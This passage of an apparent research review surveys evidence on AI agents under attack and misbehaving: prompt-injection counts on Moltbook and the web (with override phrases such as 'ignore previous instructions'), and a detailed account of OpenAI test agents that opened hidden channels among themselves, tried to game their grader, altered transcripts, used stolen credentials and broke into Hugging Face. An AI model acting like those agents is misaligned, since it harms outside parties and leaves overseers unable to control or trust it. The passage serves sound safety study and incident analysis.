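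Nobody appears to have repeated the *Agents of Chaos* trial with newer models. The nearest attempt, Kodathala's July 2026 study, turned the published cases into eight scripted attacks and ran them on 15 models. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. The trial's results with Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore be weak evidence about agents that run on other models.

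With only eight attacks, one different answer shifts a model's score by 12.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Kodathala also designed the tests to support a new defence, a separate program that checks who is asking before an agent can act. With that check, no attack succeeded on any of the 15 models. A scripted attack gives the model one prepared situation, whereas the impostor who took over Ash could try again in another channel after failing in the first.

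*AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) takes automation further by having a language model generate the attacks. It tests seven agent programs, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measures how often attacks succeed and how often the agent still completes its harmless task. Its success rates are based on a known number of attempts, which the live trials lack, but it leaves out human attackers who get to know an agent over several days and change their approach.

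## Watching open agent networks and the web

Passive measurement uses what agents or websites have already published, so researchers don't need to invite participants. They collect this material, sort it into categories and count the results. Because the researchers don't plant attacks, the counts can help estimate exposure, the factor that experimenters usually set to 1 in the accounting aid.

People cannot read all the material, so a program has to label most of it, and any labeling mistakes affect the count. Published text also seldom shows what an agent did after reading it.

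### A forum that agents check every half hour

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, the software used in the *Agents of Chaos* trial. An owner installs a text file that tells the agent to visit Moltbook at regular intervals. At each visit, the agent downloads a list of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, reading new posts and sometimes commenting or posting. Visits were scheduled every few hours at launch and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

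An agent that can reach its owner's files and accounts therefore keeps reading text from strangers and taking orders from whoever runs Moltbook. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used archived copies of the instruction files to date six changes to them. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%. This suggests that many agents followed the file. However, a wave of spam had more than doubled the posting rate in late February, so part of the fall may only reflect the end of that wave.

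### Three counts of hostile posts

Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild* (2026), searched Moltbook for attacks using keywords and text patterns. 10a Labs, in *When Agents Talk* (2026), used a language model to sort posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts that human experts had labelled for an earlier study, then gave every other item the label of the examples it most resembled.

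| | Zhang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 28 January to 5 February | 28 January to 13 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Posts collected | 137,485 | 228,684 | 1,312,238 |
| Comments collected | 345,580 | None classified | 6.7 million |
| Items labelled | 483,065 | 228,684 | 2.5 million |
| Hostile items | 15,915 attacks | 3,378 malicious posts | 179,136 malicious posts and comments |
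| Share of labelled items | 3.3% | 1.5% | 7.2% |

10a Labs and Zerhoudi and colleagues define "malicious" almost identically, as explicit malicious intent or illegal acts such as scams and privacy leaks, but the malicious shares they report differ by a factor of five. Some of the difference may be real, because the larger study includes comments and covers later weeks, when cryptocurrency promotion flooded the site. Labelling errors could also explain a lot of it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe their method but give no error rate for the automatic labels. The percentages they give for each topic also imply about 241,000 malicious items, a third more than the total they report.

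10a Labs did the most checking. Experts reviewed about 400 posts from all four categories, and a security specialist separately reviewed the posts the model flagged as malicious. The company gives no agreement score. Reviewing flagged posts removes false alarms, but reviewers could find malicious posts the model had labeled benign only in the small sample, so 1.5% may be too low.

The company's headline figure is much higher, at 18.28% of posts. About 70% of those are labeled "manipulative", a category that includes flattery and appeals to fear. The experts disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that the category may include too many posts.

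10a Labs reports 74 classes of malicious activity, each a group of similar posts that a program found by comparing their wording. The largest is a trading-signal scam from two accounts, and another is a set of predictions that civilisation will collapse, also from two accounts. The 74 is therefore closer to a count of recurring themes than of attack methods. Reading the posts produced a more useful list of attempted attacks: stealing credentials, getting agents to run commands on their owners' computers or install untrusted add-ons, routing an agent's traffic through a stranger's server, and tricking agents into upvoting.

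A single operator can also inflate a count of posts. On 31 January, two accounts published 7,179 posts, or 3% of all posts in the collection, in two spam campaigns. Of these, 4,999 were published in one minute. One campaign imitated system instructions to collect upvotes and followers. 10a Labs thinks one person probably controlled both accounts.

Zhang and colleagues report no manual check of their labels and acknowledge that keywords may over-count or under-count attacks. Their main detector classified 3.7% of the attacks, or about 590, as prompt injections. In an appendix, a different search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" found 5,105 matches in the same material. Their leading example of prompt injection is an ordinary software attack, a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system with code to exploit it.

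That example also casts doubt on another of their findings, that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones. The average attack post scored 309, but four posts with scores between 586,000 and 731,000 account for more than half of that average. Anyone who used the flaw could have inflated those four scores.

None of these collections is a complete record. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) gathered 232,000 posts from the first 12 days, slightly more than 10a Labs had for 17 days. A share such as 1.5% therefore applies only to the posts the collector retrieved.

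### How many keys leaked?

Agents need keys and passwords to use other services, and some apparently posted theirs in public. Brach and colleagues found API keys (codes that let a program use a service), passwords, and word lists that restore cryptocurrency wallets. Zhang and colleagues counted 572 matches for API keys from 101 agents.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection covers the same nine days and a month more, but they found only 26 matches for keys to cloud, payment, code-hosting and other services, plus 67 for passwords, probably because they used stricter search patterns. They tested the keys where they could and confirmed none as working. Some keys were already several days old by then, so their owners may have cancelled them, and some types can't be tested without knowing which service they belong to. A language model can also easily make up a string that looks like a key.

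These counts may leave out most of the leaks because they cover only public posts. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes OpenAI keys in plain text in the agents' private messages.

### Humans behind the agents

Wiz could read private messages on Moltbook because the site had left its whole database open to the internet. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could publish through an agent's account with a simple web request.

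Any claim that agents attacked one another depends on whether agents or people wrote the hostile posts. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European working hours, and that 13.7% of accounts showed at least one sign of shared control, such as identical posts. They did not count attacks from these accounts separately. 10a Labs left open who wrote the posts, arguing that a hostile instruction is dangerous whoever writes it. That is reasonable for a study of exposure, but the 74 classes therefore describe attacks on agents that may not have come from other agents.

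Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent. They concluded that the noise on Moltbook came from many independent people, but one person can open many X accounts. The 88-to-1 ratio is not a good guide to who was posting either, because most registered agents never posted. Even the 40-day collection has only about 121,000 authors.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell people and agents apart by their timing. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at odd moments. For each account, Li calculated:

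*Irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

Li treated a score below 0.5 as autonomous and a score above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest in between. The 9,838 accounts were fewer than a fifth of the agents in the collection. Li also traced six widely publicised episodes, including the founding of a religion and declarations of hostility to humanity, and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent.

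Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown that followed the database exposure. Moltbook reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but those owners didn't necessarily dictate the posts. The shutdown could also make a timer-driven agent look human. If nine of an agent's ten gaps between posts were exactly four hours and the other was 44 hours, the agent would score 1.5 unless the calculation left out the longer gap. Conversely, a person's script that posts on a schedule would look autonomous.

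The 15.3% is therefore a rough estimate, but Li's results and the database both make it unsafe to treat Moltbook posts as the agents' own decisions.

### The open database and the sale to Meta

The exposed database contained a login token for every agent, 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations. Wiz found how to access it within minutes by reading code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the last fix was in place about three hours later.

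An intruder could use a token to post as any agent on Moltbook, but not to directly control the computer the agent ran on. More seriously, the database let anyone edit existing posts, and Wiz changed one to demonstrate this. An attacker could have put an injection into a popular post that thousands of agents were already reading, though Wiz does not report that anyone did. The three counts of hostile content all include posts from before the fix, so some of that text may not have come from the accounts it appears under.

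Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. Their data ends on 9 March and the other studies' data ends earlier, so they all describe the site when it was new and barely moderated, not after Meta took it over.

### Hidden instructions on the web

Far more agents read ordinary web pages than read Moltbook. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches in 1.2 billion web addresses. Many were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases. After reviewing the matches, they counted 12,075 real instructions to an AI system, about 1.0 per 100,000 addresses.

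The paper's larger total of 15,387 includes cases from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. The researchers found those cases by searching for the phrases directly, so the number of machines without an injection is unknown. Dividing this total by 1.2 billion would overstate the rate.

Two reviewers each checked different matches, then cross-checked 200 of each other's decisions and settled disagreements by discussion. They automatically accepted matches in the technical headers that a server sends with a page, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. The search could not find instructions in images and would have missed unfamiliar wording and most other languages, so Khodayari and colleagues treat their rate as a lower bound.

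Just 54 instruction templates cover 95% of the cases. The most common, which tells the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. About 87% of the cases are invisible to a person looking at the page. The table shows what the instructions were for. Some served more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Cases |
|---|---|
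| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

The number of injections that were hostile depends on what counts as hostile. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but the sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. An operator who feeds nonsense to a program that copies the site may see this as self-defence. Only about 170 cases, or 1%, tried to extract secrets or trigger a harmful command, such as deleting a database. Adding the promotional cases brings the share to about 11%, and adding every kind of disruption to at most 68%.

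Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow injected instructions. They took 100 different injections, presented the page containing each one in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise it. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text did so 8% of the time, probably because plain text removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. Commercial models followed the injection in five of 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

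Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate that an agent reading random addresses from the archive would follow an injection about once in six million pages, and usually the only result would be a spoiled summary. But real agents don't read at random, and attackers can put instructions where a particular agent will look, such as in a job application. Injections may also have become more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google report that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

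If 1.5% of Moltbook posts were malicious, malicious posts were more than a thousand times as common there as injections were on the web, although the definitions differ. A single figure for how often agents encounter attacks would hide most of this variation.

### From a post to another agent's action

An agent is exposed when hostile text is somewhere it may read, and compromised when it acts on that text in a way that serves the attacker. The counts from Moltbook and the web measure only exposure, and they measure it loosely because many posts probably had few readers. When Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* examined the site, spam pushed a typical new post out of the latest 15 in under a minute. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure compromise.

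Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17% treated the attack as a topic for philosophical discussion. These replies show only what the agents wrote, which may not match what they did. In the Discord trial, the agent Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. An agent that ran a hostile command might well post nothing about it.

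Posts that describe attacks have the same weakness. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 posts that demonstrate attacks, some with what looks like output from the attacker's computer. In 15 posts, the same scanning command fails with the same error. A language model can invent such output. The repeated error looks more like a real log, but it records a failed attack.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes one attempt in more detail. An account published an emotional story about an abusive owner to draw other agents to its page, where other posts contained instructions to transfer cryptocurrency. Some agents warned others in the comments, as Doug warned Mira. Zenity Labs did not verify whether any agent sent money.

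The best evidence that Moltbook posts can lead agents to act outside the site comes from an experiment that Zenity Labs ran on the live site in February 2026. The company published posts that encouraged agents it did not control to open a harmless link, and logged the visits. In less than a week, the link received about 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. (An undated summary by Zenity gives over 900 addresses and 1,400 visits, perhaps from an earlier count.)

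However, the number of internet addresses may differ from the number of agents, because several agents can share an address, one agent can use several, and some visitors may have been people or automated crawlers. Nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link, so the 1,000 figure can't show what share of agents opened it. Agents also open links all the time, and one that does so might still refuse to run a program or send a password.

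Zenity Labs also saw other agents publish their own variations of the posts. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing one agent pass an instruction to another, which then passes it on. The company gives three examples but doesn't report how many variations there were, or whether any of them led anyone to open the link.

When the company rehearsed attacks on its own agents, posts that looked like typical prompt injections mostly failed, while posts that resembled normal contributions did better. Counts based on searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" may therefore include the attacks least likely to work and miss the more effective ones.

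Other evidence suggests that influence spreads poorly on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* reports that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' posts changed little in response to feedback or to other agents. These findings are evidence against ideas spreading gradually, but they are less relevant to attacks that succeed if an agent obeys once.

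Moltbook posts could also affect agents that never visit the site, if AI companies train new models on those posts. Brach and colleagues trained a small model on Moltbook posts, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 37% to 19%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text instead lowered the score to 21%, so the drop is little evidence of a new danger from agent-written content.

Researchers have had to leave the live site to track an instruction from start to finish. *Mind Viruses* (2026) used a small imitation of Moltbook to test ideas designed to make agents repeat them. The imitation had so few agents that some recognised the same names each time, which may have made posting seem pointless. The researchers still believe that ideas spread more easily there than they would on Moltbook.

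*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes a closer replica, built from Moltbook's published code. Agents read manipulated posts during their scheduled visits, and the researchers tested whether the content entered the agents' memory and changed a later decision, such as which of two fictional financial services to recommend. They avoided the live site because strangers' posts and software updates would have confounded the results, and because other people's agents would also have read the manipulated posts.

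## An incident investigated from internal records: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Outsiders who watch a forum for agents see only what the agents post. A company that runs agents can keep a transcript of each one, including the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Companies rarely let anyone else read these transcripts, but OpenAI did after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

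### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit flaws in software. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible, and on 8 July some stuck agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service they all used.

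By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold useful material. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

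According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also opened five customer datasets, whose names suggest a link to the test.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

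### A multi-agent system by accident

OpenAI's agents became a multi-agent system, in the sense used here, when they started answering each other's messages, although OpenAI had not set out to build one. They gave themselves names so that other agents could address them, and one agent's posts changed what others did.

The case also falls outside commercial use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, but without the usual checks for hacking.

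The incident still counts as field evidence because the intrusion reached a real company that had not agreed to it. Hugging Face suffered actual harm, as it lost control of private data and credentials and had to clean up its systems.

A company that runs a fixed pipeline on a commercial model shouldn't expect this behaviour at the same rate. When OpenAI added the instructions and software from its Codex product in preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI designed this test itself, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

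### Four sets of records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. OpenAI and Wijk's group published separate reports on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

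Hugging Face had already published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) summarizes. The reconstruction combined Hugging Face's own platform logs with logs the company had recovered from an outside machine that the agents used as a base. The security company HiddenLayer worked only from public traces, and its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) catalogues 544 files from two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data.

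| Investigator | Records | Period covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues | Message board and agents' transcripts | Mostly 7 to 13 July | Origins in training, extent of the damage |
| OpenAI | Internal logs, test runs and training runs | May to late July | The company is judging its own conduct |
| Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier on Security | Platform logs and logs from the outside machine | 9 to 13 July | Had to infer the agents' motive |
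| HiddenLayer | Files from two public repositories | Under nine hours on 11 and 12 July | Could not tell how many agents there were |

The best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible comes from comparing the two companies' records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the incident. Its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had identified. Each company found its evidence before the two compared records, so neither was relying only on the other's account.

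The timing also matches. The agents' actions peaked on 11 July, with 7,677, or 44% of the total, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Wijk and colleagues, using a different set of records, found that messages between the agents peaked on the same day.

Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the intrusion, had stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process ended these runs but don't know what it was. HiddenLayer's files are a smaller confirmation of the timing, since the last upload was at 01:38. The match could be a coincidence, because HiddenLayer saw only two of the places where the agents stored files.

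The figure of 17,600 actions is better read as a count of the recorded steps in the whole campaign than as a count of attacks on Hugging Face. About 4,900 of them took place on 9 and 10 July, before any agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Wijk and colleagues' timeline.

A claim is less strongly confirmed when Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI than when Hugging Face does. Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's records, as OpenAI did, and OpenAI drew on their outside investigation when it wrote its own report. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to verify it.

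### Warning signs that only OpenAI could see

OpenAI's report is the main source for what happened before July. In a training run on 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the notes and gaining internet access that it was not allowed to have.

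On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym. Staff found the agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy use by the agents brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI paused the tests, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted them on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages.

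Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. No outsider has checked this part of the story. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented it, because it is unflattering to the company, but OpenAI could have left out other signals.

The agents had been communicating without permission for about two months before the public heard of it, and OpenAI disclosed the behaviour only after it had harmed another company. Similar activity that stays inside a developer's systems may never become public, so incident reports may understate how often agents misbehave.

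### Who did what

HiddenLayer's researchers found much repeated work. The tools they recovered contained at least three separate solutions to one login problem, and one attack hit six copies of the same program within six minutes. They inferred that the actor had great ability, limited memory and no coherent strategy. They listed several explanations, including many copies of a model running at once, but said that the files alone could not show which was correct.

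The transcripts show that hundreds of agents were working in parallel and duplicating one another's efforts, and that some lost recent work when their environments reset. This largely explains why the activity looked from outside like the work of one forgetful intruder.

The agents had some organisation. The one that started the message board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that began with an assignment from the second agent. Other agents took over as coordinators once the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

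The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could ask the others to hold off, or it could veto a plan. In one case, an agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent, the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, called the email social engineering and vetoed it, and the first agent dropped the plan. The veto worked less well when another agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

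Agents could be impersonated here too, as when an impostor took over Ash on Discord, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally triggered an action while posting as another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

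### Why they joined

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report similarly describes them as looking for answers online. But Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think most of them wanted to learn how the test was scored.

By then the agents had a way to produce correct answers. They believed, from reading the ExploitGym paper, that a grader would also check their transcripts and reject any answer reached by cheating, but OpenAI was not using that check. The agents could apparently have got full marks by submitting the answers they had, so they did not need the intrusion even to cheat.

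Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or another agent's transcript | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
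| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Most agents mentioned both scoring and solutions, so the disagreement over motive is smaller than it first appears. When limited to one main reason, the classifier assigned scoring to about 60% and solutions or transcripts to about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect these labels closely, and the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its actions.

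Many agents wrote that the intrusion was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. This fits what Hugging Face saw. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

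No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as a reasonable authority. This is discouraging for operators who hope that agents in a large system will report one another, although these agents had no obvious way to reach a person.

### Would one agent have broken in?

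The first part of the failure was probably inherited from the behavior of individual agents. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat before they knew other agents existed. In May, an agent searching for a missing file had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential with no apparent help from other agents.

The agents then shared each discovery with one another. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others switched to the intrusion within hours. This looks like amplification, because one agent's success became available to every agent on the board.

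Some of the wider cheating effort needed more than one agent. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scoring worked. Several agents, at some risk to their own results, arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had stopped.

It is less certain whether the intrusion itself needed many agents. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps to a single agent. Wijk and colleagues credit different agents with the first access to private data and the first code run on Hugging Face's servers. They believe the group reached some milestones, mostly in its research on cheating, that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. None of the reports includes a matched control in which the agents could not communicate, although a separate offline experiment has tested the agents' first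 step.

Internal records supply some of the denominators that other case studies lack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. About 58% of the board's users joined the intrusion at some point. The share was over 90% among the 533 agents active on the board while the intrusion was gathering pace. This last figure is the best measure of how readily agents followed one another, because many of the other board users had probably finished before there was an intrusion to join.

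OpenAI's data also suggest that difficult tasks prompted agents to use the board. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time may also be part of the explanation, since agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the board, and an agent stuck on an unsolved task had longer to find it.

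These comparisons are more useful than a count of 1,200 misbehaving agents because they suggest that a company could reduce the risk by removing impossible tasks and limiting how long agents keep trying. Only an experiment could show how much either change would help.

### Reading millions of words with the help of a participant

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the outside investigators and gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way contains few agents that did not take part, so it would exaggerate the proportion that did. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Some of these transcripts were also in the first set.

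Wijk and colleagues tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check for missing participants, but the set excludes the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, so researchers can't use it to learn how participants differed from them.

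The extra time also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the main coordinator.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. The researchers checked what they could by hand but often had to rely on the agents' summaries. The summaries contained errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

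GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Counts that people could check against the raw messages, such as the number of signed messages, are therefore more reliable than judgements about motive or deception. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful test.

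The agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

### Can an invited investigator be independent?

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed with them on seven questions. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, there were three successive groups of communicating agents at OpenAI over three months. This investigation mainly covered the second group. The third gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems.

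OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Critics object that no investigation on these terms is independent. The company under investigation chose the period, controlled the data and could edit the result. It can also decline to invite the same investigators next time, which gives them a reason to soften their findings. Critics argue that OpenAI gets credit for outside scrutiny while keeping control of it, and that serious incidents call for investigators with legal powers, like those who examine plane crashes.

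In a note to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They add that OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data when asked. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits.

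The published findings partly support that defence. The report differs from OpenAI's on what the agents were trying to achieve and on whether they altered their records, which would be surprising if OpenAI had dictated the conclusions. The objection applies more strongly to the choice of questions. There are two accounts of what happened between 7 and 13 July, but only OpenAI has described how its training contributed.

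OpenAI's explanation is that the research model's training had rewarded some of the same habits. It trains models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this led agents to improvise their own channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The explanation is plausible, but the rise doesn't establish which part of the training caused it.

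Before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR described what a full inquiry into causes would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, and the table compares it with the access METR and Redwood received.

| Access that METR says an inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
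| Read complete transcripts or recreate the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

Retraining would come closest to a matched control for causes in training, but it is the most expensive item on the list. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and accepts that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The July investigation established those basic facts fairly well.

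### Other developers and the European Commission

Internal agents at other developers have also misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. They include escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what an agent had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed information. The cases provide little evidence about interaction between agents, since a single agent can do all of these things.

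Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. No outside team is known to have published an investigation of those cases as detailed as the one at OpenAI, so it is hard to say whether communication between agents played a part.

In Europe, access to internal records may come to depend less on a developer's goodwill. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that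 month.

The Commission's powers may not extend to this kind of case. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers tests like the one OpenAI was running (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). If they are right, the Commission may be unable to demand even the access that METR and Redwood had to negotiate.

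## Catalogues of reported incidents

Investigators get access to internal records for few incidents. Catalogues cover many more incidents in less depth. Their editors collect public reports and label them in the same way so readers can compare and count them. Two catalogues published in late 2026 deal specifically with agents, and both separate harm that happened from attacks that researchers only demonstrated.

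### From news story to record

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, researchers' blogs, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They compared links, quotations, dates and titles to identify duplicates, and merged 115, leaving 487 records.

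Each record needed a source the team could open and a sentence from that source describing the event. The team set aside 52 leads without such a source. A curator then labelled each record with facts such as whether the agent itself acted, how the event became public, and whether anyone was harmed.

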